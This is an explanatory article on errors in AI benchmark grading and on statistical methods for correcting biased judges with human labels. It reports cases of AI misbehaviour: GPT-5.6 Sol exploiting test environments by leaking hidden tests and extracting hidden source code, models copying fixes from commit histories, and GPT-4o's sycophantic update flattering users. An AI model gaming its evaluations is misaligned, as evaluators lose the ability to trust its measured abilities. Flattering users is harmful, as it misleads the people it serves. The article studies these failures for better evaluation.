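Suppose a grader accepts 800 of 1,000 answers, but 100 of the accepted answers are faulty and 80 of the rejected ones are correct. The grader's score is 80 percent and the true figure is 78 percent, but they are close only because the two errors nearly cancel out. Auditors rarely have time to check every answer. If they review only the rejected answers, they will conclude that the score should be 88 percent, and if they review only the accepted ones, they will conclude that it should be 70 percent. The first group could also truthfully report that 40 percent of the rejections were wrong, although the grader rejected only about 10 percent of the correct answers.

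Grading errors also affect strong and weak models differently. If a grader rejects 10 percent of correct answers, a model that is right 90 percent of the time loses 9 points, and one that is right 30 percent of the time loses 3. If the grader also accepts 10 percent of wrong answers, the stronger model gains 1 point and the weaker one gains 7. Together, these errors shrink the gap between the models from 60 points to 48.

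### Coding tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have widely used to compare models. Each problem comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that programmers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The patch passes if the tests for the fix succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do. The model cannot see the tests, which programmers wrote to check one particular fix.

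OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark. The engineers missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The auditors found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent).

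In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow, because they required details that are missing from the problem description. One problem from pylint, a program that checks code for mistakes, has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`. A model can solve the problem without creating a function of that name, but the tests then fail before checking anything. In another 26 problems, the tests were too wide, because they checked behaviour that the description leaves out. The description of one problem from the mathematics library sympy covers a single fault, but its tests come from a fix for three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed because of the other two. The last 7 problems had various other flaws.

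OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models often failed them, and unfair tests are most likely to be found among such problems, so the 59.4 percent rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. If a model could pass those 82 only by luck or memory, it could score at most 83.6 percent by skill. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, which would leave little room to measure progress. The audit was also poorly suited to finding false acceptances, because it covered problems that models often failed.

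A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the web framework Django. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models from different companies had memorized. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Faulty tests therefore lower scores less for models that have seen more of the answers, so two equally skilled models can get different scores.

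#### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. They classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's estimate of about 30 percent lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out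 any broken tasks it missed.

Some tasks had strict tests, omitted requirements or misleading instructions, which can lower scores by making a good solution fail. Others had tests that checked too little, which could raise scores by letting an incomplete fix pass. The engineers chose inadequate tests as the main flaw in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while the agents chose them in 4.1 percent. This was the largest difference between the two reviews, which suggests that the agents were better at noticing unfair tests than lax ones.

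Excluding tasks with lax tests, the broken tasks make up 23.3 percent of the benchmark by the agents' count and 24.7 percent by the engineers'. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 77 percent, but one scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed some tasks that the reviewers considered unfair. Models may have guessed the missing details, or remembered or copied the original solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change to the code.

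### Wrong answers in the answer key

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of mathematics problems with a single final answer, which should be easier to grade than code. The problems can take a specialist hours or days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and another program checks the result. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

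That figure turned out to be far too low for the benchmark as it later stood. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set. The change record in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists these results:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
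|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The benchmark had grown and changed since 2024, so the two error rates do not cover exactly the same problems. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the first reviewers missed many errors. As with proofs, checking an answer can take almost as much work as finding it. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems, so auditors could look for cases where capable models repeatedly reached an answer that differed from the key.

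According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking was similar. The original benchmark was therefore reasonable for comparing models but poor for estimating how much difficult mathematics they could do. Claude Fable 5, which led when the new version came out, scored 88 percent on the corrected Tier 4. If correct answers to all 19 flawed problems in the original Tier 4 had been marked wrong, no model could have scored more than 62 percent.

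A smaller correction in January 2026 shows that such errors can affect some models more than others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that a grader fault on one problem had affected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. Epoch also corrected an error in the statement of a second problem and gave it again to every model that had scored above 10 percent on Tier 4. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. These two therefore gained credit for both problems, worth about 4 percentage points on a test of 48 private problems, while weaker models gained nothing.

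### Code that passes its tests but is not ready to use

To find false acceptances, auditors have to examine answers that passed. In software, the obvious judges are *maintainers*, who decide which proposed changes to merge into a project's code. Besides correct behaviour, they look for readable code, documentation and consistency with the rest of the project, which unit tests seldom cover.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a small early comparison of automated tests and human review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the original programmers' tests 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff reviewed 15 of the model's patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

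Of those 15 patches, 4 had passed the tests. All 4 lacked adequate tests of their own, 3 had poor documentation, 3 had formatting or similar problems, and 1 did not implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch usable, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original programmers had averaged on these tasks. Four patches are too few to establish a rate, because even if half of all such patches were usable, a sample of four would contain no usable ones about 6 percent of the time. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the staff members knew they were reviewing a model's work.

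#### The study with project maintainers

A larger study by METR (2026) corrected several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for 95 issues. METR did not tell them who wrote each patch, and asked them to judge the patches as they would in ordinary work, but not to object to missing tests.

Maintainers can be inconsistent or change their standards, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted received an adjusted score of 50 percent. On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted maintainer scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap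 was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from a model as a good one from a person. But they may have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already part of their projects, and judged them more leniently. The gap also varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either the project's standards or that maintainer's strictness.

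Some of the rejected patches that passed the tests did not fix the problem or broke other code, and no user would want them. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These count as false acceptances only if the tests are meant to identify code that a maintainer would merge, not just code that works.

The same distinction helps explain an apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers would have accepted a patch on only one of those issues, whereas OpenAI found unfair tests in most of the problems it audited. But a maintainer can turn down a patch that works, and a problem can have an unfair test even if the patch that failed it was also wrong. METR's sample was small and not random, and it came from only three projects, none of them pylint, sympy or Django.

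METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a person needs to complete tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
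| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second of the five models by test results but ties for last by maintainers' decisions, perhaps because its code quality was noticeably worse than that of the Claude models. The benchmark's range of task lengths is too narrow for these estimates to be precise, and METR considers only the overall gap between the two columns reliable. Maintainers' scores also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference mostly disappeared when METR included only the models that were the best at their release.

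A developer who takes a score of 60 percent to mean that a model resolves 60 percent of issues would overestimate how much usable code these models produced. METR does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

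### Three scores for the same runs

Most of the patches in these studies were honest attempts. A grader's scores are harder to interpret when the model tries to get around the grader, as models in controlled experiments learn to do when trained against a flawed reward. METR (2026) tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup.

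METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in an intermediate submission that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

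| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three, and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if those runs are dropped, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. If the model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time, these tasks are beyond its horizon under the first rule, at its horizon under the second, and within it under the third. When success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, the three rules can give very different horizons.

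None of the three rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if it had tried. Counting cheating as success gives it credit for work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. All three results depend on which cheating METR detected, because an undetected successful exploit counts as a success under every rule.

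METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities, and the highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR instead used the long-term trend and OpenAI-supplied scores on other benchmarks to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

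Each confidence interval is calculated under one scoring rule and leaves out uncertainty about which rule to use. More runs would narrow the intervals without bringing the three estimates together. METR adds that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate it found may not apply elsewhere. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

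### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Failures can also reach users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company knew before the release.

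The update's results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. They also looked good in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. This time none explicitly reported sycophancy, but some worried about the change in tone and style, and some felt the model behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users in the test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

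The company's early explanation is that the problem came from the training rewards. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably increased it further because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In a shorter, earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

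This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes only the new reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed. The A/B tests shared the suspected weakness, because they too partly measured whether people liked an answer when they read it. Human judgments also failed as a proxy here, since users' immediate approval was a poor measure of whether the advice was good for them.

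By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users opt in to an early trial.

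A test for sycophancy would help catch a repeat of this failure, but not faults that nobody has thought to measure. Testers' impressions could help detect those, but one case is not enough to establish how far to trust them. OpenAI does not report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they have doubts about most updates, those doubts are of little use as a warning. The case also doesn't show how often updates with good scores have serious faults, because companies have little reason to publish detailed accounts of updates that went as planned.

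## What can be certified with a biased grader and some human labels

Audits and agreement studies measure how often a grader is wrong. An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates can correct its scores, and a few hundred human labels may then be enough to certify a model's accuracy to within a few percentage points.

### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a model answers a share b of the questions correctly. The grader passes a share t of the correct answers, its *true positive rate*, and a share f of the wrong ones, its *false positive rate*. The observed pass rate o includes passes of both kinds:

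$$o = t\,b + f\,(1-b) = f + (t-f)\,b$$

Solving for b gives the true rate:

$$b = \frac{o - f}{t - f}$$

If the grader passes 80 percent of all answers, with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.30, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or about 77 percent. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

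Suppose a second model also gets an 80 percent pass rate, but its wrong answers are more convincing, and the grader accepts half of them. Its true rate is 0.30/0.45, or 67 percent. An evaluator who reused the first model's false positive rate would report 77 percent, which is ten points too high. The correction is therefore sound only if the evaluator measures the error rates on outputs of the model being evaluated. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) argue in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge's bias can vary so much between models that evaluators have to estimate it again for each one.

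Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order. For example, suppose a judge's answers serve as the answer key for 100 questions with two possible answers each. The judge is right on 80 questions. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. Each question has only one wrong answer, so when a model and the judge are both wrong, their answers match. Model A therefore matches the key on 95 questions and model B on 85, although B is the better model by ten points. In a more realistic test, they used Llama 3 70B's answers to score the ten leading models on MMLU. The judge was right on 79 percent of the questions, but the ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed.

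A judge with high agreement can still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees with the truth on 90 percent of a model's outputs, its errors could all favour the model or all count against it, so the model's score could be ten points too high or too low. At that agreement rate on both models, the right order is guaranteed only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points, unless there is other evidence about the errors. For models two points apart, the judge would need more than 99 percent agreement on each.

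Measuring the grader's error rates again for every model is expensive, so evaluators may want to reuse old ones. If an evaluator knew the grader's error rates on the first model exactly, 10,000 grader verdicts would give that model's accuracy with a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the error rates are estimated from 200 human-labelled answers, the standard error is about 3.2 points, no matter how many grader verdicts are added. That is slightly worse than the 3.0 points from ignoring the grader and averaging the 200 human labels.

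### Prediction-powered inference

Evaluators can get more out of the same labels with *prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The evaluator takes the grader's average over many outputs, then adds the average difference between the human and grader scores on a labelled sample:

$$\hat b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (h_j - g_j)$$

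where g is the grader's score, h is the human's, N is the number of outputs with only a grader score, and n is the number with both. Suppose the grader passes 80 percent of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers it passes 81 percent, while people pass 77 percent. The average difference is −4 points, so the estimate is 76 percent.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample from the same model and the same kind of questions. A poor grader only makes it less precise. Its variance is

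$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h-g)}{n}$$

The first term is small when the grader has scored many outputs, and the second is small when the grader and the humans tend to give high scores to the same answers. If their scores are only weakly related, the second term can exceed Var(h)/n, the variance of the human average alone, in which case using the grader makes the estimate less precise.

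A tuned version avoids this by giving the grader less weight. It can be written as the human average plus a weighted adjustment:

$$\hat b = \bar h + w\,(\bar g_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar g_{\text{labelled}})$$

A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. With many grader scores, the best weight is the covariance of g and h divided by the variance of g. The variance of the estimate is then 1 − ρ² times the variance from human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. At a correlation of 0.7 this factor is 0.51, so about 102 labels with the grader are as informative as 200 without it. A weight of 1 saves somewhat fewer labels at the same correlation, about 40 percent if the two sets of scores vary equally. The best weight saves only 25 percent of the labels at a correlation of 0.5, but 81 percent at 0.9.

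In large samples, the error-rate correction is also a weighted adjustment of this kind, with a weight of 1/(t − f). For the first model above, with 200 human labels and a very large number of grader scores, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Weight on the adjustment | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision without a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 3.0 points | 200 |
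| Error-rate correction | 1.54 | 3.2 points | 176 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 2.3 points | 333 |
| Tuned version | 0.72 | 2.2 points | 376 |

The error-rate correction does worst because it adjusts too strongly for chance differences between the labelled sample and the rest. It still helps show where a grader goes wrong, because it gives separate rates for the two kinds of error.

### The factor-of-two limit

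In this example, even the tuned version reduces the standard error only from 3.0 to 2.2 points. Dorner and colleagues prove that evaluators of the strongest models should not expect a much larger reduction. When scores are pass or fail and the labelled outputs are a simple random sample, no unbiased method has a lower variance than the tuned version. They also show that if the judge's agreement with the truth on a model's outputs is at least 50 percent but no higher than the model's true score, ρ² is at most one half. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it scores.

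For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a judge also makes 100 errors. At best, the judge fails all 100 wrong answers and also fails 100 correct ones. Only half of the answers it fails are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and the judge saves 44 percent of the labels. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and fails 50 correct ones, the saving drops to 20 percent. The judge's task is harder when the model rarely fails, because the judge's errors can then be as numerous as the failures it has to detect.

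A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If 90 percent of a model's answers are correct, a judge that passed 90 percent of them at random would often agree with the truth by chance and would get the average score right, but the evaluator would need as many human labels as without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit with models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, the largest possible gain was often far below a factor of two, and it reached two only when a leading model judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, the largest possible gain sometimes came close to two but never reached it. It also stayed below two for some models that were weaker than their judge, a case the theorem does not cover. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates in the more recent study of university proofs give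 a correlation of about 0.56, which would save roughly a third of the expert labels.

#### Where the limit does not apply

The theorem compares the judge's accuracy at grading with the model's accuracy at answering, so it no longer applies if grading is much easier, as it can be with a reference answer. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to this case. If the judge's error rate is ε times the model's, the possible gain rises to a factor of 2/ε. A judge with half the model's error rate could therefore reduce the labels needed to a quarter.

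Evaluators can also ask the judge for a probability instead of a verdict. This increased the gains on MMLU in every case, and the factor slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model about 5 percent less accurate than itself. The factor stayed below two for models close to or above the judge's level. When the judge gives probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

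Evaluators can also divide the questions into groups, such as easy and hard ones, and sample each group separately. The limit may not hold within some groups, but in Dorner and colleagues' experiments, sampling by group rarely helped by more than a factor of two at the frontier. The theorem also doesn't cover biased methods.

Using a newer judge does not automatically remove the limit, because the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model under evaluation. It is most likely to apply to a newly released model that is better than every available judge, and people most need to evaluate such models.

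### Testing whether a failure rate is low enough

A developer may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some ceiling α. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the error-rate correction into a statistical test of this. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above α, and certifies the model only if there is strong evidence against that assumption. Its significance level, usually 5 percent, is the chance of certifying a model that should fail.

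If the judge flags a share T of the failures and a share F of the good answers, a model exactly at the ceiling would have a share F + (T − F)α of its answers flagged. The test lowers this threshold to allow for chance variation in the flagged share and for uncertainty about T and F:

$$F + (T-F)\alpha - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2\,T(1-T)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 F(1-F)}{n_0}}$$

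where α′ is the threshold before this allowance, n_J is the number of outputs that only the judge has scored, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of human-labelled failures and good answers.

Suppose the ceiling is 25 percent and people label 100 answers, finding 20 failures and 80 good answers. The judge flags 18 of the failures and 4 of the good answers, so T is 0.90 and F is 0.05. A model at the ceiling would then have 26.25 percent of its answers flagged. With 10,000 further outputs, the allowance lowers the threshold to 22.1 percent. If the judge flags 21.5 percent of those outputs, the test certifies the model. The 100 human labels alone would not have certified it, because that would have required 17 or fewer failures and people found 20.

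The judge helps only if it is good enough for the task. Feng and colleagues derive the condition for the test to have more *power*, meaning a better chance of certifying a model that deserves it, than a test on the human labels alone. With large samples and a true failure rate R, the condition is

$$(T-F)^2 > \frac{1}{R(1-R)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2\,T(1-T)}{R} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2F(1-F)}{1-R}\right]$$

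In the example, with R at 20 percent, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is about 0.38, so the judge helps. With the same judge, a ceiling of 10 percent and a true failure rate of 4 percent, the right side is about 1.6. The left side cannot exceed 1, so the developer would do better to use the human labels alone.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies. It kept the rate of wrongful certification at about the intended 5 percent, and it beat human labels alone when the judge was reliable. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually had more power, but the advantage of this method is that it shows which of the judge's error rates is causing problems, so a developer can choose a better judge or collect more labels of the right kind.

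The guarantee is also weaker than the abstract's claim to control wrongful certification in finite samples, because the theorem allows for an additional error that shrinks as the samples grow. The method relies on a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues warn may be imprecise with very few labels or rare failures. In the example above, the estimate of F uses only four flagged answers. The developer must choose the judge using separate data, because trying several judges on the same 100 labels and keeping the most favourable one raises the risk of certifying a bad model.

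#### Accepting some bias for a steadier estimate

With few labels, an unbiased estimate can vary so much that a slightly biased one is usually closer to the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes *constrained maximum likelihood*, which accepts some bias to reduce this variance. The method finds the failure rate, T and F that together best explain the human labels and the judge's verdicts, but it considers only plausible values of T and F, by default those inside a 75 percent credible interval from the human labels. For example, if the judge flagged 18 of 20 known failures, the method considers only values of T from about 0.78 to 0.94.

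The constraint prevents the method from fitting the data by assuming an implausibly good or bad judge. But a 75 percent interval will often miss the true value, which biases the estimate of the failure rate. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9 percent lower than with comparable methods. When they also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence and allowed each group its own error rates, the error was up to about 30 percent lower than with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. These results are good evidence for using the method to get a single best estimate, but certification requires a bound with a stated error rate, which they do not provide by themselves. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same model.

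*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar trade when measuring a judge's agreement with people. It has people label a sample of outputs chosen so that the judge agrees with other language models about as much on the sample as on the full set. This method needed 32.5 percent fewer labels than random sampling, but its estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

### What comparisons alone cannot reveal

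These methods all use human labels. Evaluators sometimes instead estimate a judge's bias from its own verdicts and remove it, as in length-controlled win rates. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that this cannot work without a further assumption.

In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer a to answer b are

$$(\theta_a - \theta_b) + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa$$

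where θ is an answer's quality, x is its length or another feature, c is the judge's preference for that feature, and κ is its preference for the answer shown first. Adding δx to the quality of every answer and subtracting δ from c leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The verdicts therefore cannot reveal which values of θ and c are right.

Suppose x is 1 for a detailed answer and 0 for a brief one, and the judge prefers the detailed answer 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. The detailed answer may be better by 1 while the judge ignores length, the two may be equally good while the judge adds 1 for detail, or the detailed answer may be worse by 0.5 while the judge adds 1.5. All three explanations predict the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts can't distinguish them. In 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that the comparisons contained no information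 about c, even after a 26-fold increase in their number. Position bias does not have this problem, because an evaluator can show the judge the same pair in both orders.

If software still reports a value for c, that value depends on an assumption built into the method. Xu and colleagues' model assumes that quality and length are unrelated, and its correction works when that is true. They tested it on an artificial benchmark where they had added empty elaboration at random. The correction raised the share of the five best answers found by five cheaper judges by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made little difference for the most capable judges, most of which already found all five.

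The correction does harm when length reflects real quality. On SummEval, the collection of news summaries, people tended to give longer summaries higher scores. The method found 52 percent of the best summaries there without the correction and 43 percent with it. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4 rather than by people, the share also fell, from 58 to 52 percent. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length reached a level between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setting. An evaluator who removes a length effect from a leaderboard without checking whether length reflects quality could make the ranking worse.

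#### Paired versions and trusted labels

An evaluator can separate quality from length by writing each answer in a brief and a wordy version with the same content. The two versions are equal in quality, so any preference between them that position doesn't explain must come from the wording. Xu and colleagues could estimate c from the verdicts this way in their experiments. The result applies only to the kind of wordiness the evaluator added, and someone has to check that the extra words add nothing useful.

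The other way is to collect some trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. With 10 or more trusted comparisons per set, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials. But the check was strict, and even with 40 comparisons, only 59 percent of corrections passed in sets where length was irrelevant to quality.

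Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, offer a broader way to use human scores. They fit a single regression to scores from people and automated graders, with separate terms for the grader, the model that wrote the answer, the question and the answer's length. For a score from 1 to 10, the simplest version has the form

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{grader} + \beta_2 \times \text{model}$$

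where φ is a position on a continuous scale that the regression divides into ten grades. β₁ measures how much stricter or more lenient the automated grader is than a person, and β₂ measures the difference between the models. A further term for each combination of grader and model can show whether a grader favours its own model. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every effect.

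A difference in strictness between graders can also explain low agreement. If an automated grader gives every answer two points less than a person does, Krippendorff's alpha may be very low even though both rank the answers in the same order. Dubois and colleagues adjust the scores for each grader's estimated strictness and recalculate alpha. If alpha rises sharply, most of the disagreement came from strictness, and a simple adjustment may fix it. If alpha stays low, the graders disagree about which answers are better.

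The paper's examples all use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how well it performs on real graders. The regression also can't remove the ambiguity that Xu and colleagues identified. A positive effect of length could mean that graders score answers higher for being long or that long answers are better. To find out whether an automated grader rewards length more than people do, the evaluator needs human scores for the same answers and a regression term that lets the effect of length differ between graders.

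#### A guarantee of stability

*Bias-bounded evaluation* needs no human labels, but it formally guarantees only that a judge's scores are stable, not that they are correct. The method, introduced in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), first measures how much the scores move under changes that should not matter, such as reformatting an answer. It then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. This bounds the probability δ that such a change moves the scores by more than a tolerance τ.

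The bound holds only if the tolerance τ is larger than the typical movement multiplied by √(2/δ), which is about 14 when δ is 1 percent. If reformatting typically moves the scores by 0.5 and the tolerance is also 0.5, the evaluator must shrink all score differences by a factor of more than 14, so a one-point gap between two answers becomes less than 0.07. The theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, so the guarantee comes from the shrinking, and the noise only uses up part of the tolerance.

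With four older judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61 to 99 percent with the original rankings. (The abstract gives the tolerance as 0.5, but the experimental settings give 0.05.) The guarantee covers only the dataset the evaluator tested, and only the changes tested or others with no larger effect. It also compares the judge's decisions only with those the same judge would have made without the bias, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would meet the bound. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's decisions without the bias need not be correct.

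### Rare failures

Human labels alone can certify that failures are rare, but the number needed grows quickly as the permitted failure rate falls. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that n independently sampled outputs contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

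If people check 200 outputs and find no errors, the error rate is below about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. A service that gives a million answers a day could still get almost 15,000 of them wrong. To lower the bound to 0.1 percent, people would have to check about 3,000 outputs without finding an error. A single error among the 200 would raise the bound to about 2.4 percent.

Published bounds can differ slightly because some are two-sided, which means they leave 2.5 percent on each side instead of 5 percent on one. Xu and colleagues use a two-sided interval for their 6,000 trials, none of which produced a harmful approval. The trials came from only 60 independent sets of answers, so the upper bound on the share of sets with a harmful approval is 6.0 percent. Treating the 6,000 trials as independent would have given a bound about a hundredth as large. An evaluator who samples ten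 answers to each of 20 prompts has the same problem, because the 200 answers may share the same few weaknesses.

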